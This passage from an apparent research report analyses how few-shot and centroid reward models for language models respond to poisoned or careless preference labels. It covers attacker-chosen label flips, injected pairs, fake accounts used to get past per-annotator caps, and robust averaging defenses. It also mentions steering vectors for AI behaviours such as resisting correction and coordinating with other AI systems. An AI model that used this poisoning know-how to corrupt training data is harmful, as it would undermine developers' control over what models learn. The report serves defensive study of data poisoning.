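| Coordinated | a pair for another behavior replaces it | shorter or longer, and turned toward the other behavior | strongest, and can bring out the other behavior |

In most cases, corrupting the first 10 to 20 percent of the pairs had little effect. Averaging explains much of this. Random sentences have roughly the same mean on both sides of the pairs, so they contribute almost nothing to the difference, and corrupting a share p of the pairs this way shrinks the vector w to about (1 − p)w. Mislabeled pairs shrink it to (1 − 2p)w on average, as careless labels do in a centroid reward model. At 20 percent corruption, the vector keeps 80 percent of its length with random sentences and 60 percent with mislabeled pairs. At 40 percent, it keeps 60 and 20 percent.

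Mislabeling also turns the vector a little, because the flipped pairs are never a perfect cross-section of the whole set. The size of the turn follows from the usual formula for the error of a random sample. Let r be the length of w divided by the typical distance of the feature differences from w. Then

tan(turn) ≈ 2√(p(1 − p)/n) / ((1 − 2p) r).

The turn is smaller when there are more pairs (larger n) and when the pairs agree with one another (larger r). Pairs written to differ in a single behavior should agree fairly well, but preference pairs differ in many unrelated ways, so their r is probably much lower. The table below gives original calculations from this formula.

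| Share mislabeled | Length left | Turn with 800 pairs, r = 1 | Turn with 100 pairs, r = 1 | Turn with 100 pairs, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2° | 4° | 21° |
| 20% | 60% | 3° | 8° | 34° |
| 40% | 20% | 10° | 26° | 68° |

The third column fits what Anderson and colleagues observed, a vector that gets much shorter but barely changes direction. The last column is a better guess for a few-shot reward model, and in that column the same share of careless labels changes the vector's direction considerably.

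A shorter steering vector steers less. Anderson and colleagues fixed the vector's multiplier in advance for each model and behavior, and they note that a developer who adjusted it afterward could undo most of the harm from mislabeling. Length doesn't affect how a centroid reward model ranks responses, so much of the damage from mislabeling in this experiment would not occur in a model used only for ranking.

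A reward model is probably more sensitive to changes in direction than steering is, however. Anderson and colleagues separately tested turning the steering vector by adding artificial points directly to the activations. Steering got worse as the angle grew, but the results varied a lot, and they conclude that steering works within a cone of directions around the original one. When the difference vector between two responses is at a wide angle to w, a small turn can reverse their ranking. If that angle is 80 degrees, turning w just over 10 degrees the wrong way is enough.

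Coordinated corruption turns the vector because the bad pairs agree with one another. If v is the steering vector of the other behavior, corrupting a share p of the pairs gives

(1 − p)w + pv.

In one of the tested combinations, the vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for resisting correction pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.67. If both vectors are equally long, the formula gives a turn of 13 degrees at 20 percent corruption and 42 degrees at 40 percent. The clean vector has a component directed against the second behavior that is two thirds of its length, and this component disappears at 40 percent corruption. In the experiment, steering toward the intended behavior got weaker and the second behavior got stronger, as the formula predicts. In a minority of cases, however, the two larger models did not show more of the second behavior.

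When the two behaviors were similar, the results were less regular. Corruption sometimes improved steering toward the intended behavior, but it still shifted the other one. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so that test and a check of the intended behavior could both miss the problem.

The number of pairs does not appear in the formula for coordinated corruption. More data makes the random part of the error smaller but leaves the turn the same. Anderson and colleagues repeated some tests with 8,068 pairs, ten times as many, and found less variation between runs but no meaningful change in the harm. (A robust average reduced much of the harm, though least reliably when the behaviors were similar.)

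Badly selected examples can change a vector's direction in the same way, even if every label is right. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a small experiment on ten concepts, with two datasets of equal size for each. One had a natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90 percent of the examples came from one group of topics. A steering vector computed by subtracting the overall mean from the mean of the examples lost 46 percent of its score on the skewed data, from 0.565 to 0.306. Its cosine with the topic direction was 0.85, so it mostly represented the topic. Removing that direction raised the score to 0.583. Preference pairs offer some protection against this error, because both responses answer the same prompt and what they share cancels out, but they don't protect against a bias that the annotators share.

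### Why 0.3 percent and 20 percent don't conflict

Wu and colleagues let an attacker choose the labels, while Anderson and colleagues corrupted pairs at random. The difference this makes is easy to calculate for a centroid model. Take again a verdict with ρ = 0.1, which an attacker can reverse by flipping the best 2 percent of the labels. If someone instead flips a share p at random, the average contribution falls to (1 − 2p) times its old value, and the verdict reverses only if chance does the rest. The probability of that is the area of the normal curve beyond

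(1 − 2p) ρ √n / (2√(p(1 − p)))

standard deviations.

| Training pairs | Chosen flips that reverse the verdict | Chance that flipping 20% at random reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 23% |
| 800 | 16 | 2% |
| 30,000 | about 600 | practically zero |

With 800 preference pairs, flipping 16 deliberately chosen labels changes the reward model in a way that flipping 160 random labels almost never does. A model can therefore be vulnerable to an attacker even if it tolerates careless labeling errors. With 100 pairs, the model is still vulnerable to an attacker and doesn't tolerate careless errors very well either.

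The experiments tested different kinds of attackers and got different results. An attack on a single target needs to change only the comparisons that involve it, and in the safety dataset a small group of near-identical responses largely determined those comparisons. Anderson and colleagues averaged over 200 questions about the behavior that the vector was supposed to capture. Such questions should lie close to the direction of w, where a reversal is hardest. Under the normal formula, reversing a verdict that nearly all pairs support requires flipping about a third of the labels, even if the flips are well chosen.

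Random mislabeling mainly shortened the steering vector, which kept more than half its length at 20 percent mislabeling. Coordinated data changed the vector's direction and was the most harmful of the three kinds of corruption. Wu and colleagues instead counted changes in ranking, which a shorter vector alone cannot cause.

In two of Wu and colleagues' robot tasks, promotion succeeded only a little more than half the time even with well-chosen flips on 10 percent of the labels, so 0.3 percent is not a general threshold.

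### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have corrupted the labels of a few-shot or centroid reward model and measured how its outputs changed. The closest studies each differ from such an experiment in an important way.

| Study | What it shares with a few-shot reward model | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, linear model | linear scorer on fixed embeddings, chosen flips | 4,500 pairs |
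| Anderson and colleagues | difference of means | 800 pairs, random selection, steering instead of scoring |
| Duan and colleagues | small scorer on fixed embeddings | 13,000 pairs, images, nonlinear scorer |
| Yang and colleagues | linear features, chosen flips | trains the assistant by DPO, without a separate reward model |

The last row refers to two 2026 studies. In one, Yang and colleagues tested an attack on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In the other, Yang and colleagues tested a defense on the same dataset and on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback.

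The missing experiment would take little compute, because a centroid model needs no training. A researcher could draw a hundred pairs from a public preference dataset, compute w, and sort the pairs by their contribution to the verdict on each of several hundred held-out comparisons. The researcher could then flip the labels with the largest contributions, separately flip the same number at random, and count the verdicts reversed in each case. Repeating this for many draws would show how much the result depends on which pairs the developer collected.

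Such an experiment would show how large ρ is for comparisons between real responses, and whether a few pairs with very large contributions dominate. It isn't needed to confirm that the calculated flips reverse a verdict, because that follows from the arithmetic.

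## Careless annotators, repeated labels and limits per person

Most wrong labels probably come from tired or hurried people, not from attackers. In a large set, such labels rarely reverse a verdict, but they still give the developer less information and make an attacker's work easier. Collecting repeated labels and limiting each person's share both help, though the limits make careless annotators harder to identify. The formulas and worked numbers below are original calculations unless a sentence names a source.

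### What random errors cost

If every label has the same chance ε of being wrong, whatever the texts, the centroid direction shrinks on average to (1 − 2ε)w and doesn't turn, as explained earlier. The noise doesn't shrink with it, because a flip changes the sign of a contribution and not its size. If the correct contributions have mean m and standard deviation s, the average of n recorded ones lies, on average,

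√n (1 − 2ε)m / √(s² + 4ε(1 − ε)m²)

standard errors above zero. For most comparisons m is much smaller than s, and the result is then almost the same as for n(1 − 2ε)² correct labels. The table applies this to 100 labels and a comparison with ρ = m/s = 0.2.

| Labels wrong at random | Correct labels worth as much | Chance of the right verdict | Chosen flips that then reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
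| 0% | 100 | 98% | 5 |
| 10% | 64 | 94% | 4 |
| 20% | 36 | 88% | 3 |
| 25% | 25 | 84% | 2 |
| 40% | 4 | 65% | 1 |

With a quarter of the labels wrong, a developer who pays for a hundred labels gets only as much information as 25 careful labels would give. The loss is larger for comparisons on which the pairs mostly agree, and at ρ = 1 the same hundred labels are worth only about 14. The last column shows that carelessness also lowers the flip budget, since an attacker has a smaller average to overcome.

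*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proves the rescaling by 1 − 2ε for centroid classifiers. It also proves that, among convex loss functions, only the one that leads to the centroid has a strong form of robustness to random label errors. Other linear methods can fail badly. On an artificial dataset with 800 training points and 40 percent random errors, a support vector machine with almost no penalty misclassified 42 percent of test points on average, while the centroid classifier misclassified none. A strong penalty removes the difference because it pulls the support vector machine's weights toward the centroid direction, as it does for a logistic head.

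The robustness can come with lower accuracy when the labels are clean. On one of the real datasets that van Rooyen and colleagues tested, the centroid classifier misclassified 19 percent of points with clean labels, against 5 percent for the support vector machine. The support vector machine did worse than the centroid classifier only when 20 percent of the labels were wrong.

### Habits that many annotators share

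Now suppose that with chance h an annotator marks the longer response, whichever is better. Let v be the average feature difference when one always subtracts the shorter response from the longer. The expected direction is then

(1 − h)w + hv,

which is the formula for coordinated corruption from the previous section. If v is as long as w and at right angles to it, a habit that decides 20 percent of the labels turns the model by 14 degrees. If v is three times as long as w, the turn is 37 degrees. That is plausible, because all pairs agree about which way length points, while they agree much less about quality.

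As with coordinated corruption, collecting more labels doesn't reduce this turn. The labels alone don't show whether it came from honest people who prefer long answers or from an attacker trying to promote long answers.

### How often annotators contradict themselves

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that RLHF data may not reflect genuine preferences, compares scores that the same person gave to nearly identical items. It uses data from PRISM and from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and counts a pair as inconsistent if its scores differ by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36 percent) in PluriHarms. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

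The median PRISM annotator was reportedly inconsistent on 56 percent of similar pairs. That figure appears to come from a much larger pool of tens of thousands of pairs, where the prompts were similar but the responses could differ, so 20 percent is the safer estimate of self-contradiction.

In 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM, the prompt and response were identical both times. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the annotator had no real opinion to report in 25 of them. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a judgment on the spot from whatever stood out. Four looked like misunderstandings of the task, and one reflected a real but unsettled view.

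In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. If their inconsistency had only been random noise, the two averages would not have differed. Leaving out the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

The 18.6 percent should not be read as an error rate, for two reasons. First, in a simulation with five annotators per prompt, drawing only from the consistent half changed 17 verdicts, but drawing only from the inconsistent half also changed 11. Any random half of the annotators would presumably change some. Second, the measure of inconsistency is debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of that person's ratings, so someone who separates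 mild requests from serious ones within a theme counts as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by this measure improves a reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predict who is inconsistent, so a developer can't use them to screen for inconsistency when recruiting.

Pairwise preference data are similarly noisy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, cite several earlier studies that put the noise in many preference datasets above 20 percent. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimated an average reliability of 0.646 for 227 annotators in MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judge each pair. This doesn't mean that 35 percent of the labels point the wrong way, because annotators could also declare a tie, and guessing would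 score about 0.33.

### When disagreement is a difference of opinion

All these estimates face the objection that people may disagree because they want different things. Liu and colleagues point out that a preference pair typically has no true label, unlike a photograph of a cat. The developers of a large preference collection, described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), kept meeting pairs so ambiguous or subjective that trained annotators could not confidently choose. (Some of the difficulty was lack of knowledge. Annotators with language-model tools did better than annotators without them, particularly on tasks with objective answers.)

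If 30 percent of annotators prefer brief answers and the others prefer detailed ones, their labels will differ even though nobody has mislabeled anything. A centroid model averages the two groups, and a majority vote on each pair mostly discards the smaller group's view. Whether that is a fault depends on whose preferences the model is meant to represent, which can't be determined statistically.

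A developer can at least separate opinion from carelessness by showing the same person some pairs twice. If each label is wrong independently with chance ε, the two labels agree with probability

1 − 2ε(1 − ε).

An annotator who makes the same choice 90 percent of the time when shown a pair again therefore mislabels about 5 percent of pairs by their own standards. Two such annotators with the same opinions would also agree 90 percent of the time. If they agree on only 63 percent of pairs, the figure cited earlier for HH-RLHF, most of their disagreement comes from different opinions or different readings of the instructions.

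Liu and colleagues compared repeated pairs with the usual practice of having an expert check some of an annotator's labels. Many pairs are close calls on which two careful people often differ, so on three of four datasets the expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels to tell a fully careful annotator from one who sometimes guesses. Repeated pairs avoid this problem because they compare an annotator's labels only with that same person's labels for the same pairs, and they needed fewer labels across a wide range of conditions.

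Repeated labels won't catch someone who always picks the longer response, or an attacker who follows a plan, because both label consistently. The test also takes more labels than a few-shot annotator may provide. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 5 percent of 2,000 items gives 100 repeats, which is more than enough, but an annotator who labels only 20 pairs would have to label nearly all of them twice.

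### Asking several people about each pair

Suppose three people label each pair, each is wrong 20 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if two or all three of them are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4 percent.

If one of three annotators always votes for the wrong response and the other two are each right 80 percent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong whenever at least one of those two makes a mistake, which happens in 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent of cases.

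| Votes per pair | Everyone wrong 20% of the time | One always wrong | Two always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | – |
| 3 | 10.4% | 36% | 100% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 18.1% | 48.8% |

With one hostile voter among three, the majority is thus wrong more often than a single ordinary annotator would be.

If carelessness is the only concern, money is better spent on labeling more pairs than on having several annotators vote on each one. A developer who can pay for 300 labels can label 300 pairs once or 100 pairs three times. At 20 percent error and low ρ, the 300 single labels are worth 108 correct ones, while the 100 majority labels are worth only 63. Voting does better if one of three annotators is hostile and reverses every label. The expected average contribution falls to 7 percent of its clean value when each annotator labels a separate hundred pairs, but to 28 percent when all three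 vote on the same hundred. Repeated labels are therefore mainly useful when some annotators may be hostile or suitable pairs are scarce.

Majority voting increases the effect of a bias that annotators share. If each annotator has a 60 percent chance of choosing a padded answer over a better short one, the majority of three chooses it 65 percent of the time, and the majority of five 68 percent.

### Limiting each person's share

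The most direct use of the flip budget is to cap the number of labels per person. If reversing a verdict takes B flips, a person who supplied at most B − 1 labels cannot reverse it alone. If two people may be working together, their labels must add up to at most B − 1.

| Flip budget, of 100 labels | Cap against one person | People needed | Cap against two together | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
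| 12 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 25 | 2 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | none works | – |

The developer has to set the cap before knowing the labels, but can check it afterward by adding up the positive contributions from each annotator's pairs. If an annotator's sum is at most half of the total S, no change to that person's labels can reverse the verdict. This also covers labels that have already been flipped, because correcting them would change only that person's labels. The guarantee assumes that everyone else's labels are correct.

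The cap can be looser if the developer assigns the pairs at random. An attacker who picks pairs will take those with the largest contributions. One who receives a random share can only flip the labels that happen to favor the verdict. With normally distributed contributions, these add up on average to s(φ(ρ) + ρΦ(ρ)) per assigned pair, where Φ(ρ) is the area under the normal curve to the left of ρ. The attacker therefore needs a share of about

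ρ / (2(φ(ρ) + ρΦ(ρ)))

of all pairs.

| ρ | Share needed when the attacker picks the pairs | Share needed when the developer assigns them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 36% |
| 1 | 21% | 46% |

Random assignment costs nothing, and for the most fragile verdicts it makes the share an attacker needs five times as large. The last column gives the share at which the attack succeeds about half the time, so a safe cap has to be well below it, especially in a small set, where one person may get several important pairs by chance.

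When labels are decided by majority vote, the limit per person should count votes instead of pairs. If three people vote on each of a hundred pairs, one annotator who votes on every pair casts only a third of the votes but can raise the expected number of wrong majority labels from about 10 to 36.

An attacker can get around a cap with fake accounts, because the cap applies to accounts and not to people. With a flip budget of 5 and a cap of 4, the attacker needs two accounts. Lowering the cap to 1 raises this to five, but the developer then needs 100 annotators instead of 25. In general, with a flip budget of B, n labels and a cap of c labels per account, the attacker needs B/c accounts and the developer needs n/c annotators. Apart from rounding, the attacker's share of all accounts is therefore B/n, whatever the cap. For ρ = 0.1 that share is 2 percent, or about 11 percent if the developer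 assigns the pairs.

The protection from a cap therefore depends on how well the identity behind each account is checked. A company that asks 25 of its own employees for four labels each gets the full protection. A public website where anyone can register gets very little, and even less if visitors can submit their own pairs, since three injected pairs were enough in the earlier example.

### Learning whom to trust

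A developer can use the labels to estimate how reliable each annotator is, rather than treating all annotators alike. Huang and colleagues do this with a method that goes back to 1979, which starts from a rough estimate and then alternates between two steps.

1. For each pair, compute how probable each possible true answer is (first response, second response or tie), given the votes and the current estimate of each voter's error rates.
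2. For each annotator, recompute the error rates by comparing their votes with these probable answers.

Once the numbers stop changing, the method drops pairs that look like ties and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. The table shows how an assistant based on Llama-3-8B did on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, after three kinds of direct training on preference pairs.

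| Dataset | Training method | Win rate, standard | Win rate, with reliability estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | DPO | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref | SimPO | 36.1% | 37.6% |
| MultiPref | IPO | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | SimPO | 6.1% | 26.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | IPO | 40.0% | 41.8% |

Most gains are between one and three points, except in one case where standard training had gone badly wrong. With a stronger base model, Qwen2.5-7B, two of the six comparisons came out slightly worse. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing which annotators to trust. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each annotation's position in the list as a stand-in, and the method still helped. Part of the gain may come from dropping contested pairs. On MultiPref, the share of pairs that counted as ties rose from 12 to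 29 percent, which would be a serious loss in a set of a hundred pairs.

Other methods can also use the labels of people who are reliably wrong. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, introduced TriTrust-PBRL, which gives every annotator k a trust value αₖ and assumes that

P(k prefers A to B) = σ(αₖ(r(A) − r(B))).

The method fits the reward model and the trust values together. It uses an annotator's labels as given if their trust value is positive, gives them little weight if it is near zero, and reverses them if it is negative. The annotators don't have to label the same pairs.

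Reversing all the scores and all the trust values leaves every probability in this model unchanged, so it is impossible to tell from the labels which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues start training with all scores at zero and equal trust, so the larger group of annotators determines which version the model learns. In simulations with four annotators who labeled 256 pairs each, the method found the right version in all 200 runs when three annotators were reliable and one was adversarial, but never when one was reliable and three were adversarial. With ten annotators, it succeeded about 99 percent of the time when the reliable ones outnumbered the adversarial ones.

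In a simulated robot task with one adversary among four annotators, the robot succeeded about 85 percent of the time with a method that weights annotators differently, and hardly ever with a standard method that weights them equally. Replacing a guessing annotator with an adversarial one improved results in three of four matched tests with 500 comparisons, because consistently wrong labels, unlike random ones, carry information that the method can use by reversing them. Hosseini and colleagues warn that the method could also reverse the preferences of a legitimate minority.

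In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) also estimate scores and annotator competence together, and report that their method is highly robust to guessing and adversarial workers.

An attacker can defeat such methods by flipping only the labels that decide a particular verdict. Someone who labels 50 pairs and flips five is still right on 90 percent of them and earns a high trust value, which gives the five flips more weight than before. Hosseini and colleagues simulated adversaries who reversed all their labels, reversed some at random, or gave noisier reversed answers, but none who targeted a particular verdict.

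Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate attentiveness without any repeated pairs. They show each user two responses from different language models, one known to be stronger. If a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

½ + η(μ − ½).

Someone who picks it only half the time is probably guessing. In experiments with 400 simulated users who gave 50 labels each, Cai and Li kept the 80 percent who seemed most attentive and trained an assistant on their labels. Its win rate against the untrained version was one to six points higher than when they trained on all users. Filtering made no difference when both responses came from the same model, although knowing exactly who was attentive would have raised the win rate from 59 to 67 percent.

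The simulated users followed the formula by design, but real users may pick the stronger model for the wrong reasons. If the stronger model also writes longer answers, a user who always picks the longer answer looks fully attentive.

### Too few labels to judge a person

All these methods need enough labels per person. The next table shows the range of true accuracies consistent with an observed accuracy of 80 percent, using the Wilson 95 percent interval, a standard formula for small samples.

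| Labels checked | Right | Compatible true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

Someone who gets 8 out of 10 right may be an excellent annotator or may be guessing. If the developer weights votes by reliability, these two cases require very different weights. The ideal weight for independent votes is ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the person's accuracy. This is 1.4 at 80 percent, 2.8 at 94 percent and slightly below zero at 49 percent. The table also assumes that the developer knows the right answers. Inferring them from the other annotators' votes provides even less evidence about a person's accuracy.

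The same problem affects large datasets in which some annotators label only a few pairs. *RE-PO* (2025), which also learns how reliable each annotator is, found a mostly reliable group in MultiPref and a tail of annotators whose labels it gave less weight. Huang and colleagues found a similar tail in the same data and traced the lowest scores mainly to people who had labeled very few pairs. A low reliability score may therefore mean only that there are too few labels to judge someone by.

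In a few-shot set, a cap on labels per person leaves too few labels to estimate each person's accuracy well. With a cap of four, even an annotator who gets all four right could have a true accuracy of 51 percent. The developer can instead test people on separate pairs with clear answers, which don't count toward the cap because they don't enter the training set. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10, about 5 percent of guessers pass and 7 percent of annotators with 90 percent accuracy fail. The test won't stop an attacker who answers the test pairs honestly. But with only a hundred training pairs, the developer can also ask a trusted person to relabel all of them, which would be far too expensive for a set of 82,000.

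## Robust averages and trimming as defenses

A developer can limit each annotator's share before collecting labels. After collection, the developer can still replace the mean with an average that is less sensitive to extreme points, or leave some pairs out. These defenses can help a great deal against injected pairs, but against label flips they improve robustness by a factor of about two at best in the standard case, and often not at all with high-dimensional embeddings. The formulas and worked numbers below are original calculations unless a source is cited.

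### Five replacements for the mean

Anderson and Phillips (2025) compared about a dozen estimators, including these four classical ones, in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*.

| Estimator | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | Take the median of each coordinate separately. |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | In each coordinate, sort the values, drop a share τ at either end and average the rest. Different coordinates may drop different points. |
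| Geometric median | Find the point whose distances to all the data points have the smallest sum. |
| Median of means | Split the data into chunks (ten by default), average each chunk, and take the coordinate-wise median of these averages. |

A newer estimator comes from Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*. It has three steps.

1. Use the median of means on a fraction of the points to get a preliminary center κ.
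2. Set aside the points used in step 1, and also the t points farthest from κ.
3. Add up the differences between the remaining points and κ, divide the sum by the total number of points, and add the result to κ.

Anderson and Phillips use half of the points in step 1 and set t to the number of bad points they expect. The final estimate then lies a little less than halfway from κ to the mean of the remaining points.

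Lee and Valiant proved that their estimator is nearly optimal for independent samples from one distribution, which may have heavy tails. The theorem doesn't cover points that an attacker has chosen. It also requires about 28 billion samples even at its loosest settings, though they didn't try to reduce the constants. The argument for using the estimator on corrupted labels therefore depends on experiments.

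### The ten pairs again

The ten pairs from the earlier example contribute 6, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −2 to a verdict. The next table shows the mean and other averages of these numbers when an attacker picks the most damaging flips. The median of means splits the numbers into five chunks of two, in the order listed.

| Average | No flips | One flip | Two flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
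| Median | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 0.75 | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| Median of means | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The median and the trimmed mean withstand one flipped label but fail with two. The median of means fails with one, because a single large flip corrupts the mean of its whole chunk.

This example averages plain numbers, the contributions to a single verdict. A developer who does this for every comparison no longer has a reward model in the usual sense, because the sign of the median is a majority vote among the pairs, and majority votes can be cyclic. Suppose one pair favors response A over B and B over C, another favors B over C and C over A, and a third favors C over A and A over B. Two of the three favor A over B, two favor B over C, and two favor C over A. No set of scores can reproduce these verdicts. To get scores, the developer has to average the feature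 differences themselves into one vector, and robust estimators perform much worse on that task.

### A limit on every rule

Some flips defeat any way of averaging. For a given pair, let a be the probability that an honest label marks the more popular response. The best possible predictor always names the more popular response, so the share A of honest labels that it gets right is the average of a over all pairs. An attacker who knows a can flip each label that marks the more popular response with probability (a − ½)/a. The share of labels that still mark it is then

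a × (1 − (a − ½)/a) = ½.

Each label is now equally likely to favor either response, and the attacker has flipped a share A − ½ of them on average. The same labels could have arisen if people's preferences were the reverse and an attacker had flipped just as many, so no rule can give the right verdict in both cases.

Annotator agreement on HH-RLHF, which averages 63 percent, limits how many flipped labels any estimator can withstand. If a is the share of annotators who prefer the more popular response in a pair, two random annotators agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals ½ + 2(a − ½)². Average agreement of 0.63 means that (a − ½)² averages 0.065, so a − ½ averages at most the square root of 0.065, or 25.5 percent. Flipping about a quarter of the labels in the right pattern would therefore erase all the preference information in the dataset, regardless of the embeddings or estimator.

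Changing a single verdict takes fewer flips. If the contributions follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, a share Φ(ρ) of them is positive, where ρ = m/s. For any rule that decides the verdict from these contributions alone, A equals Φ(ρ), and the limit is Φ(ρ) − ½. The median reaches this limit exactly because it changes sign once fewer than half of the contributions are positive.

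| ρ | Share to flip, mean | Share to flip, median (the limit) | Injected pairs that reverse the median of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 8 |
| 0.2 | 4.3% | 7.9% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 11.4% | 19.1% | 39 |
| 1 | 21.1% | 34.1% | 69 |

Over this range, the median withstands 1.6 to 2 times as many flips as the mean. Its advantage can be larger when a few pairs make very large contributions, as in the ten-pair example.

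The last column shows a much bigger improvement. One injected pair can reverse the mean if it is long enough, but it counts as only one vote in the median, whatever its length. In the earlier case of a hundred pairs spread over 400 directions, where ρ is 0.5, reversing the mean takes three injected pairs of permitted length, and reversing the median takes 39. Robust averages were invented to handle extreme values, which flips cannot introduce.

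On clean data, robust averages need more pairs than the mean to be equally reliable. If the contributions are normally distributed, the median needs about 57 percent more pairs, and a trimmed mean that drops a tenth of the contributions at each end needs about 6 percent more. At ρ = 0.2, a hundred clean labels give the correct result 98 percent of the time with the mean and about 95 percent with the median.

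### Honest minorities look like outliers

Robust averages also discard honest pairs that differ from the majority. The table uses the example with ninety helpfulness pairs and ten safety pairs. It shows the weights each estimator learns and how many label flips reverse the earlier comparison, which the safer response should narrowly win.

| Estimator | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Flips that reverse the comparison |
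|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 | 0 | wrong without any flips |
| Trimmed mean, ten dropped at each end | 1 | 0 | wrong without any flips |
| Geometric median | 1 | 0 | wrong without any flips |
| Median of means, one safety pair in each of ten chunks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 |

Three of the estimators remove safety from the reward model entirely, which is nearly what an attacker targeting safety would want. The Lee-Valiant estimator would do something similar in its second step, because the safety pairs lie farthest from a center that mostly reflects helpfulness. An estimator that uses only the vectors cannot distinguish ten honest pairs about a rare quality from ten malicious ones.

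The median of means does best here because every chunk contains the same mixture as the whole set, so the attacker has to corrupt five chunks instead of one label. But the result depends on how the developer assigns pairs to chunks. If a random assignment puts two safety pairs in each of three chunks, one in each of four, and none in the other three, the attacker needs to flip only two labels. A developer who knows the topic of every pair can distribute them evenly, but in real preference data, many of the qualities that matter have no label to sort by.

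### More dimensions than pairs

Since 2016, computer scientists have found efficient estimators whose error stays small in any number of dimensions, even when an attacker replaces a fixed share η of the points. According to Anderson and Phillips, the guarantees assume at least on the order of d/η² points, where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and a tenth of the points corrupted, this is about 400,000 points, ignoring constant factors.

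Even the mean of uncorrupted points is imprecise when there are far more dimensions than points. If every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the mean of n uncorrupted points misses the true center by about √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions. For 100 preference pairs and 4,096 dimensions, this error is 6.4. No estimator can be expected to remove the effect of corrupted points more precisely than the uncorrupted points determine the center.

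A defense can also do harm when there are too few points. Several modern estimators find the direction in which the data vary most and discard points that lie far out along it, until the variance in that direction is small enough. The variance is close to 1 in every direction when there are many sound points, but with few points it looks much larger in some directions by chance. The largest value is roughly (1 + √(d/n))² for n points in d dimensions. For 100 pairs in 4,096 dimensions this is about 55, while the usual cut-off for 10 percent corruption is 1.7, so the method keeps discarding sound points as if they were corrupted.

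Anderson and Phillips saw this happen in simulations with 500 dimensions and mostly fixed it by adding the missing √(d/n) term to the cut-off. The table gives the distance between the estimate and the true center. The last row is calculated from the formula above for 10 percent corruption.

| Estimator | 500 points | 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Filter along the direction of greatest variance, original | 13.49 | 17.06 |
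| Same filter, corrected cut-off | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, original | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, corrected cut-off | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| Mean of the sound points alone | 1.05 | 1.67 |

Quantum entropy scoring is a related filter that scores each point along many directions at once. The corrected filters do about as well as any method could. But the uncorrupted points here came from a normal distribution with the same known variance in every direction, and the corrupted points sat in a tight cluster. The convenient form of the corrected cut-off also assumes that the number of dimensions is at most 16 times the number of points, while for a hundred pairs in 4,096 dimensions it is about 41 times.

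The classical estimators mostly failed in the same simulations. When the cluster lay as far from the center as the uncorrupted points did, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and a simplified Lee-Valiant estimator all did considerably worse than the corrected filters. At high levels of corruption, they did worse than the plain mean. The median of means, however, came close to the best methods.

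Working coordinate by coordinate fails in the case of a hundred pairs in 400 directions. If the test comparison t has components of equal size along all 400 axes, an attacker can inject a pair of length B pointing the opposite way. This pair lies 20 standard deviations out along t but only one along each axis, so coordinate-wise trimming does not remove it. Any point below the median moves the median by about 1.25/n standard deviations, and a point one standard deviation out moves the mean by 1/n standard deviations. The three injected pairs that reverse the mean therefore also reverse the coordinate-wise median.

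The geometric median fails for another reason, which is that in high dimensions it nearly equals the mean when all feature differences have the same length. It weights each point by one over its distance from the center, and those distances are almost equal. If the differences are also at right angles to each other, the median and the mean are identical, before and after any label flips. The geometric median does limit the pull of a pair with an unusually long feature difference, but a developer gets most of that benefit by scaling every difference to the same length.

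### Why flipped pairs are hard to see

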